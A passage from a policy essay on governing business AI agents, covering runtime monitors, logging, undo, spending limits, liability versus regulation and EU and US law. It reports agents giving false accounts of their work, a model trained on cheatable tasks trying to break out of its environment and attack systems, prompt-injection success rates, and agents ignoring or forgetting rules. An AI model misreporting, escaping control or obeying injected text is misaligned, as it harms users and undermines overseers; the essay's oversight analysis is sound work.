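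None of these methods is designed specifically to catch the file of customer details. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that apply to whole sequences of actions. Before each action, software outside the agent calculates a score for every rule:

π(A, P, s, Σ)

The score is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the proposed action s would break the rule. It depends on which agent is acting (A), the steps it has taken so far (P), and a shared record of what all the company's agents have done (Σ). An ordinary permission is the special case that considers only the agent and the type of action. The chance of breaking at least one rule is then

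v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

Suppose one rule scores file sharing by the most sensitive data the agent has read. The agent has read customer details, which rate 3 out of 5, so the score is 0.6. A second rule limits runs to 1,000 steps, and the agent has taken 250, so that score is 0.25. The combined score is v = 1 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.7. If the agent had read no customer details, the same request would score 0.25. The shop could have a person check any request that scores above 0.5.

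The formula treats the rules as independent, and the accuracy of its scores depends on how well the shop labels its data. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, but Hossain and colleagues tested a related idea, a monitor that records which sources each file came from. It detected 89% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of attacks that led to a forbidden result fell from 43% to 5% for one agent, with a small loss of legitimate work. The monitor treats a file as sensitive if any of its sources was, so it will sometimes stop a harmless file.

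### Keeping logs, alerts and a way to undo

An agent's account of its work is unreliable. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent had reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. The shop should therefore take its log from the database and the software around the agent. OpenAI's logs for Codex include the user's request, the approval decisions and the result of each tool, which helps its security staff tell a mistake from an attack.

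Alerts should cover what the agent must not do as well as what it must do. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave older models a set of formatting rules and tracked their compliance through long sessions. One model included a required reference number in every response, while its compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% to 33%. These rules were trivial, but a shop that checked only whether its agent filed a daily report could miss a similar decline in compliance with an important ban. An alert for an unusual number of deletions would be more useful.

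Zhong and colleagues found that, where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm in their reports was unrecoverable. They built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as usual and needed less attention from the user. The shop could likewise hold each day's changes and accept them the next morning.

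Customers' corrections would then take effect a day late, and the stored logs and backups would contain personal data that also needs protection. Undo cannot recover information that has left the shop, so sharing a file needs a check beforehand. Undo also fails if the agent can delete the backups. Practising a restore every few months would reveal a broken backup before the shop needs it, and a growing number of unopened alerts would show that nobody is monitoring the agent.

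### What the deployer cannot set

Even a careful configuration depends on the model in ways the shop can only partly control. Yue's lost instruction is the easiest of these problems to correct. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a rule, let them work, and then asked them to do what the rule forbade. While the rule was in view, none of the seven models broke it. After the software had compacted the history, they broke it 30% of the time on average, and between 0% and 59% depending on the model. They broke a company's own rules most often, because models tend to refuse clearly dangerous requests even without a rule.

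Rules in the system prompt survived, and so did rules that the software reinserted after each summary. The shop can therefore prevent this kind of forgetting if its system provider allows either method. But the shop cannot make a model follow a rule that is still in its context. Of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, 38 involved instructions that the model had ignored and 28 involved instructions that compaction had removed.

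The shop also cannot see how training shaped the model. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the exercises for faults, including tasks that a model could cheat on. To test the effect of such faults, it trained a model on 80 exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its environment and attack other systems to a greater degree than before the extra training.

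Hostile text is a problem for any agent that reads what strangers write, and customers can write in the database's notes field. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test 72 attacks of this kind, ten times each. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with automatic review. Against recent Claude models, they succeeded 0.09% of the time on average without added safeguards and never with them. Using automatic review instead of full access cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two thirds, but changing the model would have cut it further. The attacks were new to every model in the test, though their designers had optimised them against an older Claude model. Attackers will adapt, so the zero result does not guarantee that future attacks will fail.

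Finally, the model can change. Some of the model names Gamage used point to whichever version the provider is currently running, so a deployer could get a new model without changing any settings. Models differ in how they respond to the same instruction, so an instruction that works today may not work on the next version. Kaptein and colleagues would require a company to register an agent again whenever its definition changes. That would catch a new prompt or tool, but could miss a model update if the model's name stays the same. The shop should use a fixed version where the provider offers one, and repeat its tests before switching.

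### Limiting the damage whatever the model does

Defenders of the organisational view can reply that the shop doesn't need to understand the model if the permissions are tight enough. Suppose the agent can edit at most 200 records a day, employees would notice a serious fault within three days, and a wrong record costs $5 to repair. The agent can then spoil at most 600 records, which would cost $3,000 to repair, whether it makes mistakes, takes excessive risks or follows a stranger's instructions.

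This is the strongest argument for careful configuration, but it holds only if the limit works as the manager believes. The $50 limit did not, because the engineer applied it to each payment. The argument also covers only damage that can be repaired. An agent that can read an address and share a file may reveal the address, which can't be undone.

Tight limits also make the agent less useful. If the database contains 50,000 duplicates, merging them at 200 a day takes 250 days. A limit of 2,000 a day would shorten this to 25 days and raise the maximum repair bill to $30,000. The shop could start with the lower limit and raise it as the agent proves reliable, though it would have to return to the lower limit after changing the model. It will probably choose the limit by comparing its own repair costs with the time saved, which leaves out the harm to customers whose parcels went to the wrong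 house.

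## Deciding whether a risk needs regulation

A shop has little financial reason to count harm to its customers when it sets its agent's limits. Whether such a gap justifies a safety rule depends on five questions:

1. Can the deployer see the risk?
2. Does it bear the cost of the harm?
3. Can it reduce the risk by acting alone?
4. Can anyone undo the harm, or pay for it afterwards?
5. Does competition punish companies that take care?

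If a deployer sees the risk, can fix it, pays for any harm and loses no business by being careful, self-interest will usually lead it to take reasonable precautions. A new rule would then add paperwork but little safety. If any of these conditions is missing, a safety rule is only one way to supply it.

### Lawsuits or rules

The main alternative is liability. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984. Four conditions determine which works better:

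- Knowledge. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, while a rule gives it to a public authority. The choice should go to whichever knows more about the risk and the cost of reducing it.
- Ability to pay. The threat of a $20 million judgment means little to a company that owns $2 million.
- The chance of a lawsuit. A company has less reason to take care if its victims are unlikely to sue.
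- Administrative cost. Courts and lawyers cost money after an accident, whereas inspectors cost money every year.

Knowledge and administrative cost often favour liability, but rules have the advantage when those who cause harm can't pay for it or are unlikely to be sued. Shavell concluded that societies had broadly chosen well by leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

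When an AI agent wrongly refuses a refund, the harm resembles an ordinary accident, since the customer knows who caused the loss and the shop can afford to pay. Pricing agents that make kettles slightly more expensive for everyone cause a harm more like factory pollution, because it is spread across many people and hard to trace.

These conditions cover most of the five questions, but not whether a company can act alone or whether competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Shavell assumes that each company chooses its precautions separately, which is often unrealistic for agents.

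### A precaution that a firm would skip

Suppose a firm's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 million of harm. Requiring a second person to approve its riskiest actions would cut the chance to 0.2% and cost $100,000 a year. If the harm occurs, the firm bears $5 million of it and other people bear the rest.

| | No second approval | Second approval | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to everyone | $200,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
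| Expected harm to the firm | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

A second approval costs $100,000 and brings society $160,000 in benefits, so the firm should require it. But the firm itself gains only $40,000, so it skips the approval without having misjudged the risk or misconfigured anything.

Full liability corrects this. If the firm has to compensate the people who bear the other $15 million, its own gain rises to $160,000, so it pays for the approval. No official has to know that second approvals exist or what they cost. If the firm finds a cheaper precaution that works as well, it will use that instead.

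This is the best reason to doubt that agents need new rules. People who lose money through a company's carelessness can often sue already, whether the company used an agent or an employee. But existing law protects them only if the threat of a lawsuit is large enough to change what the company does. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expresses that threat in a formula. The company chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

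x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, q is the chance that the victims sue, h is the harm and y is what the company owns. The company cannot pay more than it owns, so the formula uses the smaller of h and y.

In the example, the approval reduces p by 0.8 percentage points, so it is worth $100,000 to the firm only if q × min(h, y) is at least $12.5 million. That requires assets of at least $12.5 million if the firm is certain to be sued, or at least a 62.5% chance of a lawsuit if it can pay the full $20 million. A firm with $15 million in assets and an 80% chance of being sued falls short, at $12 million, and skips the approval.

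Agents can make lawsuits less likely. A customer whose address leaks may never learn which company's agent leaked it. If pricing agents overcharge a million customers by $20 each, the harm is again $20 million, but hardly anyone will sue over $20. Victims may also know nothing about agents that companies use internally. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The Claude incidents support this, since they happened in internal tests and one involved a model that Anthropic had not released.

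### Companies that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. A start-up that owns $2 million and runs the agent from the example would therefore gain only $16,000 a year from the second approval, however strict the law is about compensation.

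The start-up may also use an agent that nobody should use. Suppose the agent brings it $50,000 a year in profit. The start-up expects to pay out 1% of $2 million, or $20,000 a year, so the agent looks worthwhile to it. But the expected harm is $200,000 a year, so society loses $150,000. Even with the second approval, society would lose $90,000.

The form of liability makes some difference. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, so taking care only makes it less likely to have to pay. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so taking care removes its liability entirely. If courts count the second approval as reasonable care, a firm needs only $10 million for the approval to be worthwhile, compared with $12.5 million under strict liability. The lower threshold helps medium-sized firms but not the start-up.

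Insurance is another possible remedy, but the start-up has little reason to buy it, because nine tenths of the premium for $20 million of cover would pay for losses that it could never bear itself. A government could make insurance compulsory or require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) examines both remedies. An asset minimum of $12.5 million would ensure that the approval was worthwhile for every firm certain to be sued, but it would also exclude small companies with useful and fairly safe agents.

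Compulsory insurance works well only if the insurer can observe precautions and charge lower premiums to companies that take them. Shavell points out that insurers can check safety devices more easily than behaviour. An insurer could verify that software stops an agent from paying out more than $50. It could also verify that the software requires a second person's approval, but not that this person reads the requests. If a company's premiums don't rise when its approvers are careless, insurance could make the company less careful.

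One objection to regulation is that compliance favours large companies. A precaution that costs $100,000 takes 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $1 million, but 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $1 billion. Large companies may even welcome a rule that drives out smaller rivals. Lawmakers often exempt small companies for this reason, even though liability restrains them least.

Basing the exemption on what the agent can do would be better. A shop of any size could be exempt if its agent can pay out only $50 per customer, but a two-person company whose agent can move $20 million could not. Some small companies would still have to give up their agents, which is the right outcome for a company like the start-up, whose agent's expected harm exceeds its earnings.

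### What deployers and regulators know

Another objection is that regulators know less than companies do, which is usually true of configuration. The refund shop knows its returns policy, its staff and how much a mistake would cost, while an official would have to ask. In Shavell's model, the regulator knows how risks vary across companies but not which company poses which risk, so it sets one standard for all of them. Low-risk companies then take too much care and high-risk companies take too little.

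This ignorance can be costly, but having no rule may cost more. Suppose ten firms each use one agent, and a second approval has the same price and effect as before. Four of the agents could each cause $40 million of harm, and the other six could each cause $5 million. Each firm has $10 million in assets and is certain to be sued.

| Approach | Cost of approvals | Expected harm prevented | Net gain |
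|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Rule for all ten firms | $1,000,000 | $1,520,000 | $520,000 |
| Rule for the four riskier firms | $400,000 | $1,280,000 | $880,000 |

Liability alone achieves nothing here, because each of the four riskier firms can lose at most $10 million and so gains only $80,000 from the approval. The uniform rule does better, even though it wastes money at six firms. A regulator that could identify the riskier agents, perhaps from their permissions, would do better still.

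Shavell found that when liability still gives companies a substantial reason to take care, the best policy is usually to combine it with a lower regulatory standard than regulation alone would require. The standard sets a minimum, and the fear of lawsuits leads riskier companies to exceed it. When companies can escape most of the cost, as in the ten-firm example, liability adds nothing to regulation.

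Deployers don't always know more than regulators. A shop cannot see how training shaped its agent's model or what instructions its rivals have given their agents. If it underestimates the risk, even full liability may not lead it to take enough precautions. Suppose the firm in the first example believes each probability is a tenth of its true value. It then expects the approval to save $16,000 instead of $160,000, and skips it.

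An extended version of Shavell's model covers this case, in which the regulator knows something about the risk that the companies do not. To get this knowledge, a government has to test models, as the UK's AI Security Institute does, or require developers to share results and deployers to report incidents. If deployers' ignorance of the risk is the only problem, it may be enough to require the developer to tell them what it knows and let them choose their own precautions.

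The objection that rules freeze practices that should change is especially strong for agents. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. A law requiring a person to approve every such command might have seemed obviously right, yet companies might have kept the weaker safeguard because of it. The calculations here also assume that approvers read what they approve. A second approver who clicks "yes" without reading does not reduce the risk to 0.2%.

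Lawmakers can make a rule less likely to tie companies to outdated methods by specifying a result. For example, a rule could require a company to be able to restore any deleted customer record within a day, without saying how. Companies could then adopt better methods as they appear. Such a rule is harder to check, because an inspector has to see a restore succeed instead of checking a setting. A rule that does prescribe a method could expire after two years unless lawmakers renew it.

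Enforcing a regulation also costs money when nothing has gone wrong, because authorities ordinarily check compliance whether or not harm occurs (Shavell 2012, *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*). Under a negligence rule, a court examines a company's precautions only after an accident, which about one firm in a hundred has each year in the first example. The second approval produces a net gain of $60,000 per firm, so a rule requiring it is worthwhile only if enforcement costs less than that per firm. Inspecting a random tenth of firms each year might be enough to enforce it, provided the penalties are high.

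### Risks that a company cannot reduce alone

Competition can deter a company from taking a precaution that liability would otherwise make worthwhile. Suppose the second approval also delays refunds, and a shop that adopts it loses $80,000 a year in profit as customers move to faster rivals. With full liability, the approval saves the shop $160,000 but now costs it $180,000. If a rule required every shop to add the approval, customers would have no faster rival to move to, and the cost would fall back to $100,000.

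Some of that $80,000 may reflect a real preference for speed. A rule would then make every customer wait, and lawmakers should count that delay against the rule. Competition can also reward care if customers can tell which shops are safer, but they usually cannot inspect an agent's permissions, so a careful shop struggles to charge more.

Companies may also neglect a risk because each leaves it to another. In *Least Cost Avoidance*, Garoupa and Dari-Mattiacci (2007) analyse accidents that either of two parties could prevent, and conclude that each may take too little care. They call this the tragedy of common safety and argue that regulation can remove it. For example, the refund agent's system provider and the shop could each set a safe payment limit, but each might leave it to the other. If the provider could set a safe default for all its customers for $10,000, while 1,000 shops would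 spend $500 each to set their own, a rule should require the provider to do it.

Agents that deal with other companies' agents are even harder to control. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of deployment by the minimum governance the interacting agents share. The examples and the last column below apply those tiers to the shop. The last column goes further than Reid and colleagues, who make no policy recommendations.

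| Tier | Example | Who can act | What the law might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | The shop's refund agents share a log | The shop | Liability for harm to outsiders |
| Federated governance: several organisations follow agreed rules | The shop's agent buys kettles from suppliers' agents in an online marketplace | The marketplace and its members together | A duty on the marketplace to enforce its rules |
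| Open environment: no central authority | Agents belonging to unknown customers submit claims over the internet | Many organisations, through shared standards and public infrastructure | Common standards, such as a way to identify an agent's owner |

The deployer has less control at each step. In the first tier, the shop can correct the shared log. In the marketplace, it can correct its own agent but not a supplier's, and companies with conflicting interests may disagree about the rules. In the open environment, failures can arise from the behaviour of a whole population of agents. Reid and colleagues identify gaps in coordination that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close.

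The tiers show who can act, but not who may be harmed. For example, an agent that works entirely inside one company can still leak a stranger's medical records. The analysis also excludes cases where people break rules they have agreed to, so it is little help in deciding whether a marketplace's members need a regulator to enforce those rules. A deployer can regain some control in an open environment by restricting what its agent may do there, but this makes the agent less useful.

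### Four risks compared

The answers to these questions differ across four risks discussed earlier. The entries are judgements, and some would change with the details of a deployment.

| Question | Refund agent overpays | Database agent leaks addresses | Model tends to cheat on tasks | Trading agents all sell at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the deployer see the risk? | Yes | Mostly | Often not | Only its own part |
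| Does it bear the cost? | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Can it act alone? | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Can anyone undo or pay for the harm? | Yes | Often not | Depends on the task | Only partly |
| Does competition punish care? | Little | Somewhat | Possibly, among developers | Yes |
| Reasonable response | No new rule | Limits on access, plus liability | Testing and disclosure by the developer | Market-wide safeguards |

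Even a badly misconfigured agent that overpays refunds doesn't call for a new rule, because the shop loses its own money and has every reason to correct the refund limit. A leak of customers' addresses may have an equally simple cause within the organisation, but it makes a good case for regulation because it harms other people and compensation cannot make an address secret again.

The risk that would justify a trading rule is still only plausible. A rule forcing every fund to change its strategy could be expensive and might address a problem that never appears. Tests by a central bank cost much less and could show whether a stronger measure is justified. Waiting is also risky if the first clear evidence would be a crash.

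### Whether to prohibit fully autonomous agents

Some people would go further than regulating how companies use agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) divides AI systems into five levels according to how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. The refund agent is at the fourth level, since people decide which tools exist and the agent decides which to use and when. At the fifth level, the system creates and runs new code.

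Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, and considered how autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control the code that an agent can reach and can block dangerous connections in advance. An agent that writes and runs its own code could cause a breach that nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

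Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could compensate for human error and help researchers understand human intelligence. Some also expect artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most kinds of task, to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over such a system. That may be right, but it doesn't establish how much benefit people would give up by keeping control.

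Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy in two different ways, which would make a ban on developing fully autonomous agents harder to apply. In their table of levels, they classify any system that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous. That would include ordinary coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, even when they work in an isolated test environment. Elsewhere, they limit the term to systems that can do this "beyond predefined constraints". On that narrower definition, full autonomy depends partly on configuration, because a deployer could make an agent fully autonomous by removing strict limits set by its developer. A ban on development would then target the developer rather than the company that removed the limits.

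The evidence is more useful for identifying kinds of harm than for measuring them. The review does not estimate how much risk rises from the fourth level of autonomy to the fifth, or how that increase compares with the effect of changing the model or tightening permissions. It finds that some benefits, such as assistance and efficiency, can also grow with autonomy.

The case for regulation is strongest where a mistake could kill people, because compensation cannot undo the harm. A rule could forbid giving an agent control of a missile system unless people can reliably stop it. The same rule would achieve little for an agent that writes code in an isolated test database of invented customers. Mitchell and colleagues favour semi-autonomous systems and call for reliable overrides and better ways to verify that agents stay within their limits. A regulator could require both without prohibiting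 agents that write code.

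## What current law requires of developers and deployers

As of December 2026, AI-specific laws place most of their duties on the developers of the largest models. Companies that deploy agents have fewer duties under these laws, and the most detailed ones, in the European Union's AI Act, do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a careless deployer faces more legal risk from data protection law, financial regulation and ordinary lawsuits than from AI-specific laws.

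The table sorts the main legal instruments by whom they bind and by whether they cover the model, the product built on it, an organisation's use of that product, or the resulting harm.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it reaches | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers | Model | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | System providers and deployers | Product and deployment | Begin in December 2027 or August 2028 |
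| California's SB 53 | Mainly large developers | Model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Model | Due to begin in January 2027 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Model and internal controls | Voluntary |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organisations that use agents | Deployment | Voluntary |
| Rules of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority | Financial firms | Deployment | In force |
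| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software companies | Harm | Covers products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| California's AB 316 | Anyone sued for developing, modifying or using AI | Harm | In force since January 2026 |

### How the EU AI Act classifies an agent

Most of the EU AI Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6, a system can fall into this category in two ways. It is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent assessment under certain other EU laws, as many medical devices do. It is also normally high-risk if its use appears on a list covering eight areas, including recruitment, education and the administration of justice.

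Refunds for kettles are not on the list, so the high-risk duties would not apply to the refund agent, however much money it could pay out. They would apply if the shop used the same agent to rank job applicants. Listed systems that only do a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment are exempt, unless they profile people, which ranking applicants would normally involve.

The classification therefore depends on an agent's purpose, not its permissions. An agent that assesses whether someone can afford a $500 loan is high-risk, while one that moves $20 million between a company's own accounts probably isn't.

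The provider sets the purpose through its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if these materials present it as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. This would make it difficult for a company selling a general-purpose agent to avoid the high-risk category by never mentioning recruitment. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes high-risk uses. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, and even the final guidelines would not bind courts.

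If the provider has clearly excluded recruitment and the shop uses the agent for it anyway, the shop changes the agent's intended purpose and takes on the duties of a provider. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the original provider must normally help a company in this position by supplying technical documents, a list of known failures and access for testing. But it owes no such help if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. The shop would then have to meet a provider's obligations for a model it cannot inspect, which is a good reason to respect the exclusion.

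Even with guidelines, many cases will be hard to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The study predates the Act's final text, but some of the difficulty remains. For example, it is unclear whether an agent that trains a company's own employees counts as "educational or vocational training".

### What applies now and what has to wait

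White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026. The law postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products and their safety components.

According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the reason for the delay was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would check compliance. A delay is reasonable when companies have no standard to follow, but it means that for another 16 months, a company whose agent ranks job applicants has no duty under the Act to assign a competent person to oversee it or to keep its logs.

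The Omnibus also weakened a duty that applies to every deployer, including the refund shop. Deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. This makes a breach much harder to prove, because an official who could have tested whether employees understood an agent's limits must now show that the company offered no support at all.

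A separate set of rules covers developers of general-purpose models, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. If a model poses "systemic risk", which in practice means it is among the most capable, its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Most developers show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. When Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, 24 developers had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had refused.

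The code gives more attention to agents than the rest of the Act does. Signatories must assess the risk of losing control of a model and the risk that it helps with cyberattacks, and they must test the model with tools, as part of an agent. They have much more freedom in choosing safeguards, because the code lists ways to make agents safer, such as methods of identifying them and tools for monitoring incidents, but lets the developer decide which are "appropriate".

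### Whether deployers must carry out human oversight

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this leaves a serious gap, because deployers do not have to implement the oversight that providers design. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at the shop and the agent rejects 900. The provider's instructions require a person to review every rejection, but the manager reviews only 18. If Gardhouse and colleagues are right, the shop would not be breaking the Act even after December 2027.

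The text of the EU AI Act suggests that deployers must implement the human oversight measures that providers specify. Article 26 requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use a system according to its instructions, and Article 13 requires those instructions to include the human oversight measures. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which makes little sense unless deployers are supposed to implement them. Article 14 likewise refers to measures that are "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer".

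The shop could therefore choose who reviews the rejections, and when, but it probably could not leave 882 of them unreviewed. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to complex oversight mechanisms. They are right that the Act never states the duty in one plain sentence, and no court has settled the question, but the claim that deployers need not implement these measures is too strong.

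Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to do more than passively monitor a system. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

More seriously, the Act requires competent overseers but sets no standard for how well they perform. The manager could open all 900 rejections, spend four seconds on each and finish in an hour. In Anthropic's experiment, most paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so counting reviews alone may provide little protection. Article 14 also requires, where appropriate, a way to halt the system "in a safe state", but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent that takes irreversible actions may have no such state to return to.

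### Reporting serious incidents

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities.

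The amended AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance gives an incorrect medical analysis as an example of an indirect link.

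This test suits agents because the provider does not have to decide whether the settings or the model was the main cause before reporting. But the provider could still conclude that the system played no part, on the grounds that an employee had set it up wrongly, so the duty gives companies a reason to blame user error.

Under Article 73, a provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Without this rule, a company could make an incident impossible to replay by replacing the faulty model. Deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. However, Gardhouse and colleagues find no specific requirement that a system provider report the results of its investigation, so other companies may never learn from the incident.

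### Three criticisms of the EU's approach

One of Gardhouse and colleagues' three broader criticisms is that the Act regulates models and systems, although an agent's risk also depends on its tools, permissions and surroundings. If the shop raises its refund agent's limit from $50 to $50,000, the Act imposes no new duty. This criticism is mostly right, and the main omission is permissions. But the Act does take some account of how people use a model, since the same model can be high-risk in recruitment and not in refunds.

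Another criticism is that responsibility is split among several companies. A refund agent depends on the model's developer, the system provider, the shop and the company that supplies the payment tool. The tool supplier is neither a model provider nor a system provider, so the Act leaves its cooperation largely to private contracts. Supervision is also split when different companies make the model and the agent. The Commission's AI Office then supervises the model and a national authority supervises the agent, although the harm may come from the combination. If one company makes both, the AI Office supervises both.

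Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that authorities already collect. This would be cheap and could reveal, for example, that the same model had failed in three countries. It wouldn't give the shop the information it needs to set up its own agent.

The last criticism is that regulators lack capacity. In late 2025 the AI Office had 125 staff for all its work, which included promoting AI as well as regulating it. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 200 people working on implementing the Act, 100 of them in the AI safety unit, but hiring them would be hard at current pay.

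| Employer | Base pay for senior or specialist technical roles |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000–$422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

Gardhouse and colleagues also note that METR alone employs 30 people to evaluate mainly one kind of risk. The comparison is a little unfair, because the AI Office can demand documents and fine companies, while METR has relied on companies' cooperation. But the office still needs experts who can judge whether a developer's evidence is sound, and it is unclear where the office will get the computing power for its own tests. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus has since expanded the office's enforcement role.

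Of the three problems, capacity is probably the most urgent, because better wording would not solve it. Most of the Act's reporting also happens before a product goes on sale, but an agent's risks often appear when a deployer connects it to new tools. Regulators would need ongoing information about agents in use, and enough people to examine it.

### American rules for large developers

Two American states have passed laws on the most advanced models. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its main duties apply only to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover models they use only internally, which matters because a company may run its most capable agents itself before selling them.

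Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act is similar in scope but requires reports within 72 hours. Neither law specifies how a business must configure an agent.

Gardhouse and colleagues see these laws as an alternative to the EU's approach because they base duties on the kind of developer instead of the kind of system. This avoids arguments about whether a use is on a list, but it leaves out capable agents from smaller companies. California's law still depends partly on a technical threshold, so it doesn't cover models trained with fewer operations, however capable they are.

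The penalties are also modest. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, the limit would be €15 million. A single $1 million fine will not make a $5 million precaution worthwhile.

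The state laws may not last. *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, describes a federal proposal to override state AI laws. The proposal had not become law when AGORA collected the text in July.

The federal government has relied mainly on cooperation. In June an executive order requested a month of access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in a draft (Defense One 2026, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*). On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised this preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry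 accord*).

The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to some, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

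The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The Claude incidents fit that description well. But an auditor who starts on 31 December may have to wait a month for the standards, and because the standards are internal, they could differ between companies. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing. An outside auditor could still find problems that a company has missed, especially with access to logs and staff. Others will have little basis for judging the audits unless the companies publish the standards and the results.

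### Rules for organisations that use agents

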